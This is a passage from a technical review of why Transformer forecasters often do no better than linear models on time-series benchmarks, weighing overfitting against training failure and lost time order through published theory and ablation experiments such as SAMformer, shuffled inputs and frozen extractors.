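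Attention is further restricted because softmax weights are positive and sum to one. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (Duthé, Evangelou and Liu, 2025) shows that a single attention head with no other layers cannot represent a rule that needs both positive and negative weights, and that it smooths series that follow such a rule too much. The rule 2x(L) − x(L − 1) for a straight line is one example. The forecaster in Chen and colleagues' own proof is another, since it adds two past values and subtracts a third. A network can avoid this limit by using two heads, one for the values to add and one for those to subtract, but then both heads must learn the right positions.

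For a recurrent network, the equivalent is a gate that ignores its input. To keep 99% of a value for 24 steps, a constant forget gate must be 0.9996, so the sigmoid that produces it must receive about 7.8. But with constant gates, the weights that a single memory cell gives to past values can only fade at a steady rate as those values get older. To pick out the value from one particular hour, the network must either combine several cells or open a gate at the right moment, which requires the time of day or a way to count steps.

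### When the values enter the scores

In a real Transformer, the scores rarely depend on position alone. The network usually adds the position code to a representation of the value, and computes queries and keys from the sum. If vᵢ stands for the value at step i and cᵢ for its code, the score between steps i and j has four parts:

score = (cᵢ with cⱼ) + (cᵢ with vⱼ) + (vᵢ with cⱼ) + (vᵢ with vⱼ)

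Only the part that compares one code with another is the same in every window. The other three parts vary with the data, including its noise. The network can suppress them by storing values and codes in separate directions and using only the codes, but it has to learn to do this.

Copying one step is hard to learn and averaging is easy, but leftover noise in the scores affects averaging more. If the noise moves the lead of 8.4 up or down by 1, the weight on the copied step varies only between 97.3% and 99.6%. If the network instead gives equal weight to 14 daily values to reduce their noise, and each score contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance of the average rises by about a quarter. With a standard deviation of 1, it more than doubles.

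Noisy weights raise the error on training windows as well as on new ones, so they are not in themselves overfitting. Overfitting begins when training uses the three data-dependent parts. In any finite training set, some way of letting the values influence the weights will happen to reduce the training error slightly, even if the true weights are fixed. Gradient descent will find some of these chance improvements. This is probably the strongest version of Chen and colleagues' argument. The harm depends on how many chance improvements the network can represent and how much training data there is, as it does for the extra weights of a linear model.

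Not all variation in attention is noise. *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (2026) examines a trained forecaster that also receives future weather data. Replacing the weather inputs with their training averages made the attention nearly uniform, so it had been responding to the weather rather than following a fixed template of positions. Weather known in advance is useful information for a forecast. However, the time of highest attention was a poor guide to the forecast itself. Over three training runs, the median error of the forecast peak was zero hours, while the peak derived from attention was off by between one and six hours. The layers after attention evidently do much to shape the forecast, so it is risky to infer what a network has fitted from its attention weights alone.

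### A theory of training: Ke and colleagues

Ke and colleagues analyse how a simplified attention network learns to predict one step ahead. The network has m heads. Each head scores every value in the window x by multiplying it by the last value, x_d, and by a trainable number wᵣ. It then averages the window with the softmax of these scores. The forecast is a sum of the averages, each multiplied by a sign aᵣ that is randomly set to 1 or −1 and never changes:

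f(x) = (1/√m) · Σᵣ aᵣ · (average of x with weights softmax(x_d · wᵣ · x))

In the artificial training data, the next value is positively correlated with the last one, so gradient descent at first pushes each wᵣ towards the sign of its aᵣ. Ke and colleagues call this pattern asymmetric learning. For the window (1, −1, 2), a head with w = 0.5 and a = 1 gives more weight to values with the same sign as the last one, and contributes 1.64 (before division by √m). A head with w = −0.5 and a = −1 gives more weight to values with the opposite sign. Its weighted average of the window is −0.65, so it contributes 0.65. Both heads push the forecast up, towards the sign of the last value.

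Predicting that the next value will have the same sign as the last is usually right for a correlated series, but wrong when the sign changes. Ke and colleagues test only on steps where it changes. They argue that the trained network cannot reduce its error on these steps to the noise level, regardless of its width or training time. For a one-step version of NLinear, weights that reach the noise level do exist.

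In their analysis, the training error falls almost to zero, but the network fails on new data. This failure looks like the overfitting that Chen and colleagues describe, but it comes at least partly from the model having no position code, so it loses the order of the values. If we swap two of the earlier values, its forecast stays the same, while the correct forecast generally changes. No choice of wᵣ can therefore give the right rule, and more training data would not help.

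Three other features of the result limit how far it applies to real Transformers. It compares what attention learns in training with the best weights a linear model could have, which makes the comparison uneven. The test also leaves out the easier steps, where the sign stays the same. If consecutive values are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, only about one step in seven changes sign. Finally, the number of heads the theorem requires grows with the seventh power of the number of training examples, so 100 examples give a factor of 10¹⁴.

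The proof also appears to contradict itself. One part requires every wᵣ to stay within 0.01 of its starting value. These values come from a standard normal distribution, so fewer than 1% are close enough to zero to change sign. Yet about half would have to change sign to match the signs of aᵣ. The claim about the direction of the first training steps is sound, but the theorem as printed does not establish where training ends. Ke and colleagues ran no experiments on their network and compared only published benchmark scores. They suggest remedies including patches and position codes that favour recent steps, but PatchTST already uses patches and a position code.

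### A theory of the best case: linear attention

In *Why Do Transformers Fail to Forecast Time Series In-Context?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) leave training aside and ask how well attention can forecast with the best possible parameters. Their data are autoregressive, meaning each value is a weighted sum of the previous p values plus new random noise. They study linear self-attention, which omits the softmax. The network receives the history as overlapping runs of p + 1 values, with an empty slot for the value to predict.

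For one layer, the forecast is again a weighted sum of the last p values, but the weights depend on the history:

ŷ = w₁(G) · x(n) + w₂(G) · x(n − 1) + … + w_p(G) · x(n − p + 1)

G contains the average products of nearby values in the history, which measure its variance and short-range correlations. Each weight is a linear function of G. A classical linear predictor uses the same p values with constant weights.

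Zhou and colleagues prove that the best linear attention layer always has a higher expected squared error than the best linear predictor when the history is finite. For Gaussian data, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the length of the history. Adding layers can reduce the gap but never makes linear attention more accurate than the best linear predictor.

The reason is that the layer has no way to produce a constant weight. It has to build its weights from G, and G fluctuates from one history to the next. The best it can do, to a first approximation, is to multiply the correct weights by an estimate of the noise variance, scaled so that it equals 1 on average. This estimate is an average of about n squared Gaussian shocks, so its variance is 2/n. The gap is therefore

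extra error ≈ (2/n) · (variance of the best forecast)

Suppose each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, and the series has variance 1. The best one-step forecast has a variance of 0.81, which leaves an unavoidable error of 0.19. With a history of 100 steps, linear attention adds about 0.016 to this error, an increase of 8.5%. With 1,000 steps, it adds less than 1%.

Noise in the window gets into the weights, so this extra error resembles overfitting, but it is not overfitting in the sense used here. The theorem compares the best possible parameters, so there is no training set whose noise the model could fit, and the error is the same on training windows and new ones. A longer history would remove it, but more training series would not.

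The experiments agree with the theory. On artificial series with p = 3, 5 and 7, a longer history improved linear attention without closing the gap to least squares, and extra layers helped less and less. Zhou and colleagues also fed the predictions back in to forecast many steps ahead, and the forecasts collapsed to the mean. The best possible forecast of a stationary autoregressive series also approaches the mean, so the collapse counts less against linear attention than it may seem to, although linear attention reaches a given level of error in fewer steps.

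Whether data-dependent weights help depends largely on the data. For a single autoregressive process, fixed weights are the best possible, so adjusting them to the history can only add error. The proof does not cover a model that forecasts many different processes, as in the tests by Butera and colleagues, where the best weights differ between windows. Zhou and colleagues warn against taking their result as proof that Transformers cannot fit time series. They also note that the softmax and the layers between attention layers, both absent from the theory, may make real networks more capable.

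### Lost time order

Zeng and colleagues mainly blame attention's loss of time order, which they think positional encodings only partly prevent. Attention compares elements in pairs. This suits language because a word has meaning by itself and a sentence often remains understandable after some reordering, but a single electricity reading means little without its place in the sequence.

Zeng and colleagues tested how much the Transformers use the order of the values in the input window by randomly shuffling them. A model that relies on order should do much worse on the shuffled input. These are the squared errors at a 96-step horizon, averaged over five runs.

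| Model | Exchange-Rate, in order | Exchange-Rate, shuffled | ETTh1, in order | ETTh1, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.395 | 0.824 |
| FEDformer | 0.161 | 0.160 | 0.376 | 0.753 |
| Autoformer | 0.152 | 0.158 | 0.455 | 0.838 |
| Informer | 0.952 | 1.004 | 0.974 | 0.971 |

On Exchange-Rate, shuffling the input window made little difference to the Transformers' errors, so they were hardly using the most recent value, which is the best guide to future exchange rates. But their failure to use order cannot fully explain why they did worse than Linear, because Linear had a lower error with a shuffled window than any of the Transformers had with an ordered one, at all four horizons.

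Shuffling the input doubled FEDformer's error on ETTh1, so the model clearly used the order of the steps. It also forecast about as well as Linear. Both FEDformer and Autoformer process runs of steps instead of single ones, which preserves some order without a position code. Informer, which treats each step separately, did not use the order on ETTh1 and forecast poorly. It did use order on Traffic, where removing its position code raised its error from 0.719 to 1.035. The loss of order therefore depends on the design and the dataset, and attention does not make it inevitable.

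Training error should help distinguish overfitting from a failure to preserve the order of the inputs. A network that cannot distinguish yesterday's value from last week's should do badly even on its training windows, whereas an overfitted network should do well on them. Zeng and colleagues' test errors alone cannot show which problem a network has.

### Evidence on overfitting itself

Zeng and colleagues blame overfitting for the Transformers' errors with long windows and on exchange rates. They also suggest that overfitting, due to the large number of parameters, partly explains why linear models do better in general. But one of their experiments is evidence against this. They trained FEDformer and Autoformer on one year of Traffic data (8,760 hours) instead of the usual 12,281 hours. If fitted noise were a large part of the error, training on 29% less data should have clearly increased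 the error. Instead, the error fell in seven of eight comparisons, including from 0.587 to 0.568 for FEDformer at 96 steps.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that a complete year may show the seasonal patterns more clearly. Alternatively, the shorter period may have resembled the test period more closely, in which case a smaller distribution shift could have hidden an increase in overfitting. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out overfitting, but it doesn't support the idea that these two models did badly on Traffic because they had too little data.

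Overfitting also occurs in networks with fixed weights, such as TSMixer. Its best dropout rate was 0.7 or 0.9 in 26 of 28 combinations of dataset and horizon, so the heavy dropout it needed on three of the ETT datasets was typical. Chen and colleagues tuned the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), which has both recurrent gates and attention, over the same range of rates. TFT's best rate was 0.7 or more in only 11 of the 28, although its forecasts were far worse. On ETTh1 at 96 steps, for example, its error was 0.674 and TSMixer's was 0.361. If data-dependent weights were the main source of overfitting, we might expect TFT to need heavy dropout more often than TSMixer.

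The rates are not fully comparable, because dropout affects the two networks differently. TSMixer applies it only to the corrections that its mixing layers add to the window, so even at a rate of 0.9 a direct linear path from the window to the forecast remains. Strong dropout restrains only the parts of TSMixer that go beyond a linear forecaster. The same rate might prevent a network without such a path from learning anything. The need for dropout also depends on the data, and on M5, a much larger retail dataset, the best rate for TSMixer was zero.

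Chen and colleagues' "full MLP" is a starker example of a model that forecast poorly even though its weights are fixed after training. It connects every value in every channel to every output. At a 336-step horizon on ETTm2, its error was 1.765, against 0.268 for TSMixer and 0.616 for a convolutional network, which also has fixed weights. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of parameters. With seven channels and a 512-step window, a single layer of the full MLP needs 8.4 million weights, 49 times as many as a linear map that all channels share. But they also describe ETTm2 as less stationary than Weather, where the convolutional network did about as well as TSMixer, so distribution shift may be part of the cause.

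Among models with data-dependent weights, PatchTST is the clearest counterexample, since it roughly matched TSMixer and usually beat linear models. Its design suggests why. Like other Transformers, it adds each attention layer's output to that layer's input, and its final layer assigns fixed weights to the patches by position. The network can pass the window through almost unchanged, use the last layer for the daily cycle, and use attention only for corrections, so attention doesn't have to learn to copy with a lead of 8.4. The difficulty of learning fixed weights therefore matters much more for designs in which the forecast has to pass through attention than for those with a linear route around it.

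Li, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Mlinear*, take the opposite view to Chen and colleagues and treat fixed weights as a drawback. Their model makes two linear forecasts, one with weights shared by all channels and one with separate weights for each channel, and uses attention to decide how to combine them in each window. On Electricity, ETTh1 and ETTm1, this data-dependent combination had a lower error than a fixed combination of the same two forecasts in 11 of 12 cases and tied in the other, with an average improvement of about 1%. Some of this may come from an extra training objective that rewards each forecast separately. The largest gains, of up to 2.6%, were on ETTh1, the smallest of the three datasets, where any overfitting from the added flexibility should have been worst.

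## Experiments that freeze, remove or inspect parts of the networks

Several groups have looked for the cause of poor forecasts by changing one part of a network at a time. They froze weights at their random starting values, replaced attention with something simpler, scrambled the input, or examined what a trained network had learned.

### A Transformer that misses a linear rule

Ilbert and colleagues made the strongest case for training failure, using the artificial data mentioned in the first section. Each input is a table of random numbers with 7 channels and 512 time steps. They drew one table of weights at random, used it to turn every input into 96 future values per channel, and added noise. They used 10,000 input-target pairs for training and 5,000 for validation. Because all channels follow the same rule, there are 70,000 training examples for the 512 weights behind each future step.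 Least squares should therefore overfit very little, with an extra error of about 0.7%.

The Transformer has one attention layer and a final linear layer:

forecast = (X + A(X) · X · V · O) · W

X is the input, with one row per channel. V, O and W are learned matrices, and W maps 512 past values to 96 future ones. The attention matrix A(X) is seven by seven, because attention here compares channels rather than time steps. The weights on past time steps are in V, O and W, which stay fixed after training, so only the amount each channel takes from the others varies with the data. This experiment therefore tests data-dependent weights between channels, but not the weights on past steps that Chen and colleagues blame. The channels in these data are unrelated, so ideally each would take nothing from the others.

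The network can represent the rule exactly, by setting O to zero and W to the true weights, but after training its validation error was well above that of least squares. Ilbert and colleagues then froze the attention layer at its random starting values and trained only W. The error dropped, even though the network could no longer represent the rule exactly. The error stayed above that of least squares, and some of that gap is unavoidable because the frozen layer adds a changing mixture of channels to every channel, and W cannot remove the mixture without also losing part of the signal.

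Ilbert and colleagues argue that this is not overfitting, because training the attention layer adds only 2% to the number of trainable parameters. The 2% figure is uncertain. They report an internal width of 16, which would give the attention layer 32,768 weights, two-thirds as many as the 49,152 in W. But their table of model sizes allows for only 1,024, or about 2%.

The exact number of attention weights hardly matters, since the training set contains 6.7 million target values. If attention weights overfitted the way a linear model's weights do, 1,024 of them would raise the error by about 0.015% of the noise variance, and 32,768 by about 0.5%. The main weakness of this argument is that attention weights, unlike a linear model's weights, pass through an exponential. A few of them can therefore change the output a great deal, and their number does not limit how much noise they can fit.

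Another of their results supports training failure as the explanation. Weight decay, which shrinks large weights and often reduces overfitting, did not help. At low strengths the network behaved as before, and at a higher strength training did not converge. The researchers could easily have tested this directly by drawing new pairs for every training step, because artificial data are unlimited. There would then be no fixed training set to overfit, so any remaining gap would have to be a training failure.

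### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The method that did work was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Ordinary training looks for parameters with a low training error. SAM looks for parameters whose error stays low even after the worst small change to them, where "small" means within a distance ρ. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest.
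2. Move the parameters a distance ρ in that direction.
3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to the original parameters and update them with the second gradient.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) steers training away from sharp minima, where a small change in the weights can raise the error steeply. Near a minimum with curvature λ, moving the weights a distance ρ in the steepest direction raises the error by about λρ²/2. With ρ = 0.1, the rise is 0.005 if the curvature is 1, and 50 if it is 10,000. In Ilbert and colleagues' experiment, the curvature was about 10,000 times as large after ordinary training as after SAM. With SAM, the same Transformer matched least squares.

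They also examined whether concentrated attention caused the failure, since researchers in language and vision have linked it to unstable training. After one pass through the data, the failed network's attention matrix was close to the identity, which means that each channel attended almost entirely to itself. But a rescaling method that spread the attention out did not solve the problem, and the successful network trained with SAM had attention nearly as concentrated as the failed one's. Ilbert and colleagues conclude that the concentration is harmless here. The formula supports this conclusion, because the whole network reduces to a linear forecaster when A(X) is the identity.

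SAM's success does not rule out overfitting, because SAM changes the training objective as well as the path the optimizer takes. Like a ridge penalty, it can raise training error while lowering error on new data. Training failure is still the more likely explanation, because there are so many target values and weight decay did not help.

### SAMformer on real data

SAMformer is this small Transformer with RevIN added, trained with SAM. Ilbert and colleagues tested it on eight of the standard datasets with a 512-step window and five random seeds. They also trained the same network without SAM, and TSMixer with and without SAM. The table gives squared errors at a 96-step horizon, next to NLinear's scores from 2022.

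| Dataset | Transformer without SAM | SAMformer | TSMixer without SAM | TSMixer with SAM | NLinear, 336-step window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.509 | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.374 |
| ETTh2 | 0.396 | 0.295 | 0.308 | 0.305 | 0.277 |
| ETTm1 | 0.384 | 0.329 | 0.336 | 0.327 | 0.306 |
| ETTm2 | 0.200 | 0.181 | 0.211 | 0.190 | 0.167 |
| Electricity | 0.182 | 0.155 | 0.173 | 0.171 | 0.141 |
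| Traffic | 0.420 | 0.407 | 0.409 | 0.409 | 0.410 |
| Weather | 0.227 | 0.197 | 0.214 | 0.189 | 0.182 |
| Exchange-Rate | 0.292 | 0.161 | 0.343 | 0.233 | 0.089 |

SAM lowered the Transformer's error by 17% on average across all horizons. It also made the results much more stable, cutting the standard deviation between seeds from 0.154 to 0.001 on Traffic at 336 steps. The strong dependence on starting weights without SAM is typical of training failure.

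But TSMixer, which has no attention, had the same trouble. Its standard deviation in that test was 0.277, and SAM lowered its average error by almost 10%. The problem that SAM solves is therefore not specific to data-dependent weights. (Both gains may be slightly too large, because Ilbert and colleagues appear to have chosen ρ by test score.)

The paper's main comparison includes no linear forecaster, but NLinear had a lower error than SAMformer in 20 of the 32 combinations of dataset and horizon, even with a shorter window. SAMformer's average lead of 14% over TSMixer also depends on weak scores for TSMixer. On Electricity at 96 steps, Ilbert and colleagues got an error of 0.173 for TSMixer, while Chen and colleagues had reported 0.131. SAM brought a badly trained Transformer roughly to the level of a linear model, but not clearly beyond it.

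Another test suggests that training can miss the best solution even without attention. Ilbert and colleagues fixed SAMformer's attention matrix at the identity, which makes the network a linear forecaster with RevIN. On ETTh2 at 96 steps, its error was 0.346, with a standard deviation of 0.055 across seeds. NLinear, a nearly identical model, had an error of 0.277. A linear forecaster's lowest training error doesn't depend on the seed, so the wide spread suggests that training often stopped far from the best solution.

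They also tried attention across time steps, without SAM, and found that attention across channels had a 13% lower error on average. This fits the idea that data-dependent weights on time steps are especially troublesome, but they did not report testing whether SAM fixes this problem too.

### Untrained feature extractors

Many recent forecasters have the same three stages: RevIN, a feature extractor that processes the window, and a linear layer that produces the forecast. Li and colleagues froze the feature extractor at its random starting values and trained the rest. They did this with PatchTST, whose extractor uses attention; MTS-Mixers, which uses MLPs; and the convolutional networks TimesNet and SCINet. The window and the horizon were both 336 steps.

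| Model | ETTh1, trained | ETTh1, frozen | ETTm1, trained | ETTm1, frozen | ETTh2, trained | ETTh2, frozen | ETTm2, trained | ETTm2, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.431 | 0.429 | 0.366 | 0.371 | 0.331 | 0.328 | 0.276 | 0.280 |
| MTS-Mixers | 0.414 | 0.423 | 0.378 | 0.377 | 0.353 | 0.351 | 0.291 | 0.282 |
| TimesNet | 0.493 | 0.428 | 0.406 | 0.384 | 0.358 | 0.342 | 0.304 | 0.306 |
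| SCINet | 0.467 | 0.428 | 0.404 | 0.386 | 0.365 | 0.349 | 0.329 | 0.299 |

The frozen version had the lower error in 12 of the 16 comparisons. RLinear, which has no feature extractor, had errors of 0.420, 0.370, 0.325 and 0.273, and its errors on ETTh2 and ETTm2 were lower than those of every network.

Even with a random extractor, the final layer can learn something close to a linear forecaster. If a random matrix turns a patch of 16 values into 128 numbers, those numbers almost certainly still contain all the information in the patch, and a linear layer can recover any weighted sum of the original values from them. Shortcut connections also carry the input past the random layers.

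More surprisingly, training the extractor made forecasts worse. In principle, training could have left the extractor's weights unchanged, so the trained network should be able to fit the training data at least as well. If it did, the higher test error comes from overfitting or distribution shift. Overfitting seems slightly more likely, because freezing tended to help less when there was more data. ETTm1 and ETTm2 cover the same period as ETTh1 and ETTh2 with four times as many steps, and freezing helped TimesNet and SCINet less on the larger dataset in three of four cases. For TimesNet, the gain from freezing was 13% on ETTh1 and 5% on ETTm1. However, 336 steps is two weeks of hourly data but only three and a half days of 15-minute data, so the forecasting tasks differ too.

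Data-dependent weights were not the reason freezing helped. Freezing helped TimesNet and SCINet most, and their convolutions apply the same weights to every window. PatchTST is the only one of the four models with attention, and its results changed by less than 2% on every dataset.

Li and colleagues then plotted the weights of networks trained on ETTh1 with a window and horizon of 96 steps. When the extractor was an MLP, neither its weights nor those of the final layer showed a clear pattern, but their product closely resembled the weights of a single linear layer. When the extractor was attention, the final layer's weights showed the same pattern as the single linear layer on their own. Both networks had learned nearly the same linear map from past to future, which helps explain why their scores on the ETT data are so close to RLinear's.

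### Replacing attention with fixed weights

Another way to test attention is to replace it and retrain the network. Zeng and colleagues did this with Informer, using a 96-step window. They first replaced every attention layer with a linear layer, so the weights no longer depended on the input. Next they kept only the linear layers and the embedding, which turns each time step into a longer list of numbers. Finally they reduced the model to a single linear layer.

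| Dataset and horizon | Informer | Linear layers instead of attention | Embedding and linear layers only | One linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, 96 | 0.865 | 0.613 | 0.454 | 0.400 |
| ETTh1, 720 | 1.181 | 0.902 | 1.051 | 0.515 |
| Exchange-Rate, 96 | 0.847 | 1.003 | 0.173 | 0.084 |
| Exchange-Rate, 720 | 2.478 | 2.102 | 2.026 | 0.763 |

Replacing Informer's attention with linear layers, which use fixed weights, lowered the error in seven of the eight combinations tested, and by 29% on ETTh1 at 96 steps. On Exchange-Rate at 96 days, however, the modified network still had 12 times the error of a single linear layer, so most of Informer's excess error there came from other parts of the network.

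The result is different for newer Transformers. Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025), in *Why Attention Fails*, replaced the attention matrix in PatchTST, which compares patches, and in iTransformer, which compares channels. They tried four replacements:

- all zeros, which removes attention completely;
- the identity, so that each patch or channel sees only itself;
- equal weights for all patches or channels;
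- a table of weights that the network learns in training and then applies to every window.

None of these changes affected the error much on most datasets, and on some the error fell. On Weather at 96 steps, for example, PatchTST's error was 0.157 with attention and 0.154 with equal weights. Removing attention completely raised the error slightly more on Electricity and Traffic, but equal weights or a learned fixed table restored the original accuracy. Those two datasets evidently require some exchange between patches or channels, but the weights for that exchange don't need to depend on the input.

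Liang and colleagues also lengthened PatchTST's patches step by step until one patch covered the whole window. With a single patch, there are no other patches for attention to compare, so the network is effectively an MLP. The error hardly changed. Moretti and colleagues had also found little change in error when they replaced iTransformer's attention with a feedforward layer.

These results count against the overfitting explanation for PatchTST and iTransformer. If their attention fitted a lot of noise, fixed weights should have clearly lowered the test error, as they did for Informer. Attention seems to have made little difference either way, since it is unlikely to have helped and harmed by equal amounts on so many datasets.

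### Removing the nonlinear functions

Both the attention and the feedforward layers of a Transformer are nonlinear. The feedforward layers contain activation functions, simple nonlinear functions that let a stack of layers represent more than a single linear map. In *SDE*, Weng, Han and colleagues (2025) suspected that these functions cause overfitting, because a time series carries less information per step than text does. They removed the activation functions from a Transformer and from Mamba. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries a memory from step to step like a recurrent network, and it uses the input to determine what to store and what to read out. The table shows squared errors on ETTm1, averaged over four horizons.

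| Model | With activation functions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.815 | 0.653 |
| Mamba | 0.674 | 0.635 |
| Transformer with patches | 0.414 | 0.406 |
| Mamba with patches | 0.395 | 0.391 |

Removing the functions lowered the Transformer's error by 20% and Mamba's by 6%. Without them, training also reached a less sharp minimum, which Weng and colleagues take as a sign of less overfitting. Ilbert and colleagues used the same measure of sharpness as evidence that attention is hard to train. We can't tell from sharpness alone which explanation is right, because a network can end up in a sharp minimum whether it has fitted noise or become stuck.

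Removing the activation functions didn't change the number of parameters, because these functions have none in a standard Transformer. The softmax and the data-dependent attention weights also remained. At least a fifth of the plain Transformer's error therefore came from something other than attention alone. The simplified Transformer still did much worse than a linear model, which scored 0.434 in the same set-up.

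Patches made a much larger difference. They halved the Transformer's error, from 0.815 to 0.414, with attention and the activation functions still in place. Removing the activation functions after that cut the error by only 1% to 2%. The main problem on this dataset was apparently the use of single time steps as inputs. A single reading carries too little information to be usefully compared with others, whereas a patch shows how the values change over several time steps.

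### Shuffled inputs

Zeng and colleagues shuffled the input window and found that some Transformers hardly used the order of the steps. They also tried a milder change, swapping the window's two halves. On ETTh1 at a 96-step horizon, the swap raised Linear's error only from 0.395 to 0.431, while a full shuffle raised it to 0.824. The daily cycle probably explains why the swap did so little harm. Half of a 96-hour window is exactly two days, so after the swap every position still holds a value from the same hour of the day as before.

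On Exchange-Rate, which has no such cycle, the swap hurt Linear more than the full shuffle did. Its error rose from 0.080 to 0.169 with the swap and to 0.133 with the shuffle. After the swap, the last few positions hold only values that are about seven weeks old, whereas a full shuffle puts a mixture of older and newer values there.

Weng and colleagues repeated the shuffling test with more kinds of network, including SegRNN, a recurrent network that reads the series in segments. They shuffled only the test data and measured squared error at a 96-step horizon.

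| Model | ETTm1, in order | ETTm1, shuffled | Exchange-Rate, in order | Exchange-Rate, shuffled | Traffic, in order | Traffic, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.383 | 0.988 | 0.083 | 0.210 | 0.656 | 1.679 |
| SegRNN | 0.336 | 0.982 | 0.083 | 0.252 | 0.651 | 1.634 |
| Mamba | 0.517 | 0.922 | 1.260 | 1.401 | 0.634 | 1.859 |
| Transformer | 0.643 | 0.884 | 0.730 | 0.738 | 0.788 | 1.846 |
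| iTransformer | 0.345 | 0.892 | 0.087 | 0.242 | 0.396 | 1.945 |

SegRNN depends on order as much as Linear does and forecasts at least as well, so a recurrent network can learn to use position. iTransformer also depends heavily on order, which makes sense because it applies linear layers along time and uses attention only across channels.

The plain Transformer's small loss of accuracy on ETTm1 is partly due to its high starting error. After shuffling, every model's error on that dataset is between 0.88 and 0.99, close to the error of about 1 from always forecasting the mean. The plain Transformer starts at 0.643, so it has less accuracy to lose than a model that starts at 0.383. On Exchange-Rate, however, the plain Transformer does ignore order. Shuffling barely changes its error of 0.730, which is almost nine times that of Linear. By the previous section's argument about lost time order,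 this points to a failure of training or design rather than overfitting.

### Longer windows

Zeng and colleagues' main evidence for overfitting is how models respond to longer input windows. They forecast 720 steps ahead on the Traffic and Electricity datasets, using 12 window lengths between 24 and 720 steps. The linear models improved a great deal as the window grew, while the Transformers stayed about the same or got worse. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the Transformers fit noise in the additional history.

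Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with windows of 96, 336, 512 and 720 steps. Their linear model improved markedly between 96 and 336 steps and levelled off towards 720. TSMixer did best at 336 or 512 steps and was about as good at 720. The older Transformers gain nothing beyond about 192 steps, and Chen and colleagues too describe them as prone to overfitting.

At a 720-step horizon, lengthening the input window from 96 to 720 steps increases a linear forecaster's weights from 69,120 to 518,400. A Transformer that treats each step separately applies the same matrices to all of them, so its number of weights hardly changes. Based on parameter counts alone, we would therefore expect a longer window to increase overfitting more in the linear model. If the Transformer overfits more with a longer window, the cause must be the extra noisy values that attention can respond to, not extra parameters.

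Training difficulty could produce the same curves. As the previous section showed, one step's attention score needs a larger lead over the others as the window grows. PatchTST avoids much of this difficulty by comparing a few dozen patches, and Weng and colleagues confirmed that it benefits from long windows of up to 720 steps. Data-dependent weights alone therefore do not prevent a network from using a long history.

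Another experiment by Zeng and colleagues suggests that the older Transformers also made limited use of short windows. The models forecast the same 720 hourly steps from either the 96 steps just before them or the 96 steps before those. With the older input, FEDformer's error rose by 6% on Electricity and 2% on Traffic. Autoformer's rose by 13% on Electricity and did not change on Traffic. For forecasts a month ahead, these models seem to have relied mainly on regular cycles, which are much the same in any four-day stretch.

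### Inside trained Transformers

Liang and colleagues also added noise to a trained network's attention scores, blended its attention weights with equal weights, and applied similar disturbances to its feedforward layers. Disturbing attention hardly affected the forecasts, even when the attention output had changed completely, but disturbing the feedforward layers made the forecasts much worse.

Next, they set the position codes to zero in a trained PatchTST and in a Vision Transformer, an image classifier with almost the same design. The classifier's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 32.4%, but PatchTST's error stayed at 0.142. PatchTST doesn't need the codes because its final linear layer already weights the patches by position.

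These tests don't show whether attention goes unused because the data don't require it or because the network fails to learn it. Liang and colleagues therefore built a series that does require it, made of a sine wave, noise, and a triangular pulse every 80 steps. The height of each pulse depends on a hidden state, and in most cases each state fully determines the next. To forecast the next pulse, a model has to find the latest one in the window, read its height, and apply the rule that links one state to the next.

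PatchTST did not learn the rule. For one of the states, the correct height was 2, but the network often forecast about 1.75 or a value closer to 1. In the example Liang and colleagues plot, the network gave almost no attention to the patch with the latest pulse. That pulse apparently had a height of zero, so the network would have had to detect the absence of a pulse. The information was in the window and the rule never changed, so neither low predictability nor distribution shift can explain the errors. They look more like a failure to learn than like fitted noise, although Liang and colleagues do not report the training error.

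Liang and colleagues blame the embedding, the linear layer that turns each patch into the numbers that attention compares. They argue that a linear layer cannot represent concepts such as "pulse", and found that freezing the embedding at its random starting values did not affect accuracy. But PatchTST's attention was just as replaceable on Weather when they used convolutional, MLP or residual embeddings, so they acknowledge that a linear embedding cannot be the whole explanation. Adding more layers did not help much and sometimes caused overfitting. Forecasting Weather may not require attention, so trying the other embeddings on the pulse series would have been a better test.

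*Superposition Is Not Necessary*, a study from May 2026, looks at the feedforward layer instead. Researchers have found that layers in language models often store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. To look for it, they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's activity from a few entries in a learned dictionary. If many features overlap, a larger dictionary should separate more of them and better preserve the original network's behaviour.

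The study used a PatchTST with one layer instead of the usual three, and as few as 16 dimensions. This small network matched the published results at 96 steps on Weather (0.148 against 0.152) and Electricity (0.130 for both), but did worse on Traffic (0.390 against 0.367) and ETTh2 (0.292 against 0.274). The study replaced the layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it and measured the effect on forecasts. Making the autoencoder's dictionary eight times larger changed the error by only 0.2% on average. Multiplying the most active dictionary entries by five moved the forecasts by about 0.03 on the standardised scale, compared with typical forecast errors of 0.2 to 0.5.

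The average obscures differences between datasets. On Traffic, over half of the entries in the bigger dictionaries were inactive at three of the four horizons, but on most datasets the share was below 7%. The abstract's description of large parts of these dictionaries as inactive therefore applies mainly to Traffic. A larger dictionary also helped most on Traffic, where the small dictionary raised the forecast error by 3.0% at a 336-step horizon and the large one raised it by 1.2%.

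To check whether the feedforward layer had any effect, the study set its activity to zero. At 96 steps, the error rose by between 1% and 7% on the four ETT datasets, but by 40% on Traffic, 55% on Weather and 131% on Electricity. Even the trained Transformer makes little use of its nonlinear layer on the ETT data, which may explain why linear models compete so well there.

Removing the nonlinear layer from the trained network raised its error on Electricity to 0.302, but a linear forecaster trained from the start scores 0.140. A network comes to depend on the parts it has during training, so removing one afterwards raises error more than training without it. The large increases therefore don't mean that the other datasets require a nonlinear layer to the same degree.

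The study concludes that the standard benchmarks do not require the rich internal features of language models. On this view, a large network's extra capacity goes mostly unused, and a simple model already captures most of what can be predicted. However, the study did not examine the attention layer, and a network can also look simple inside because it has missed a pattern, as PatchTST did with the pulses.

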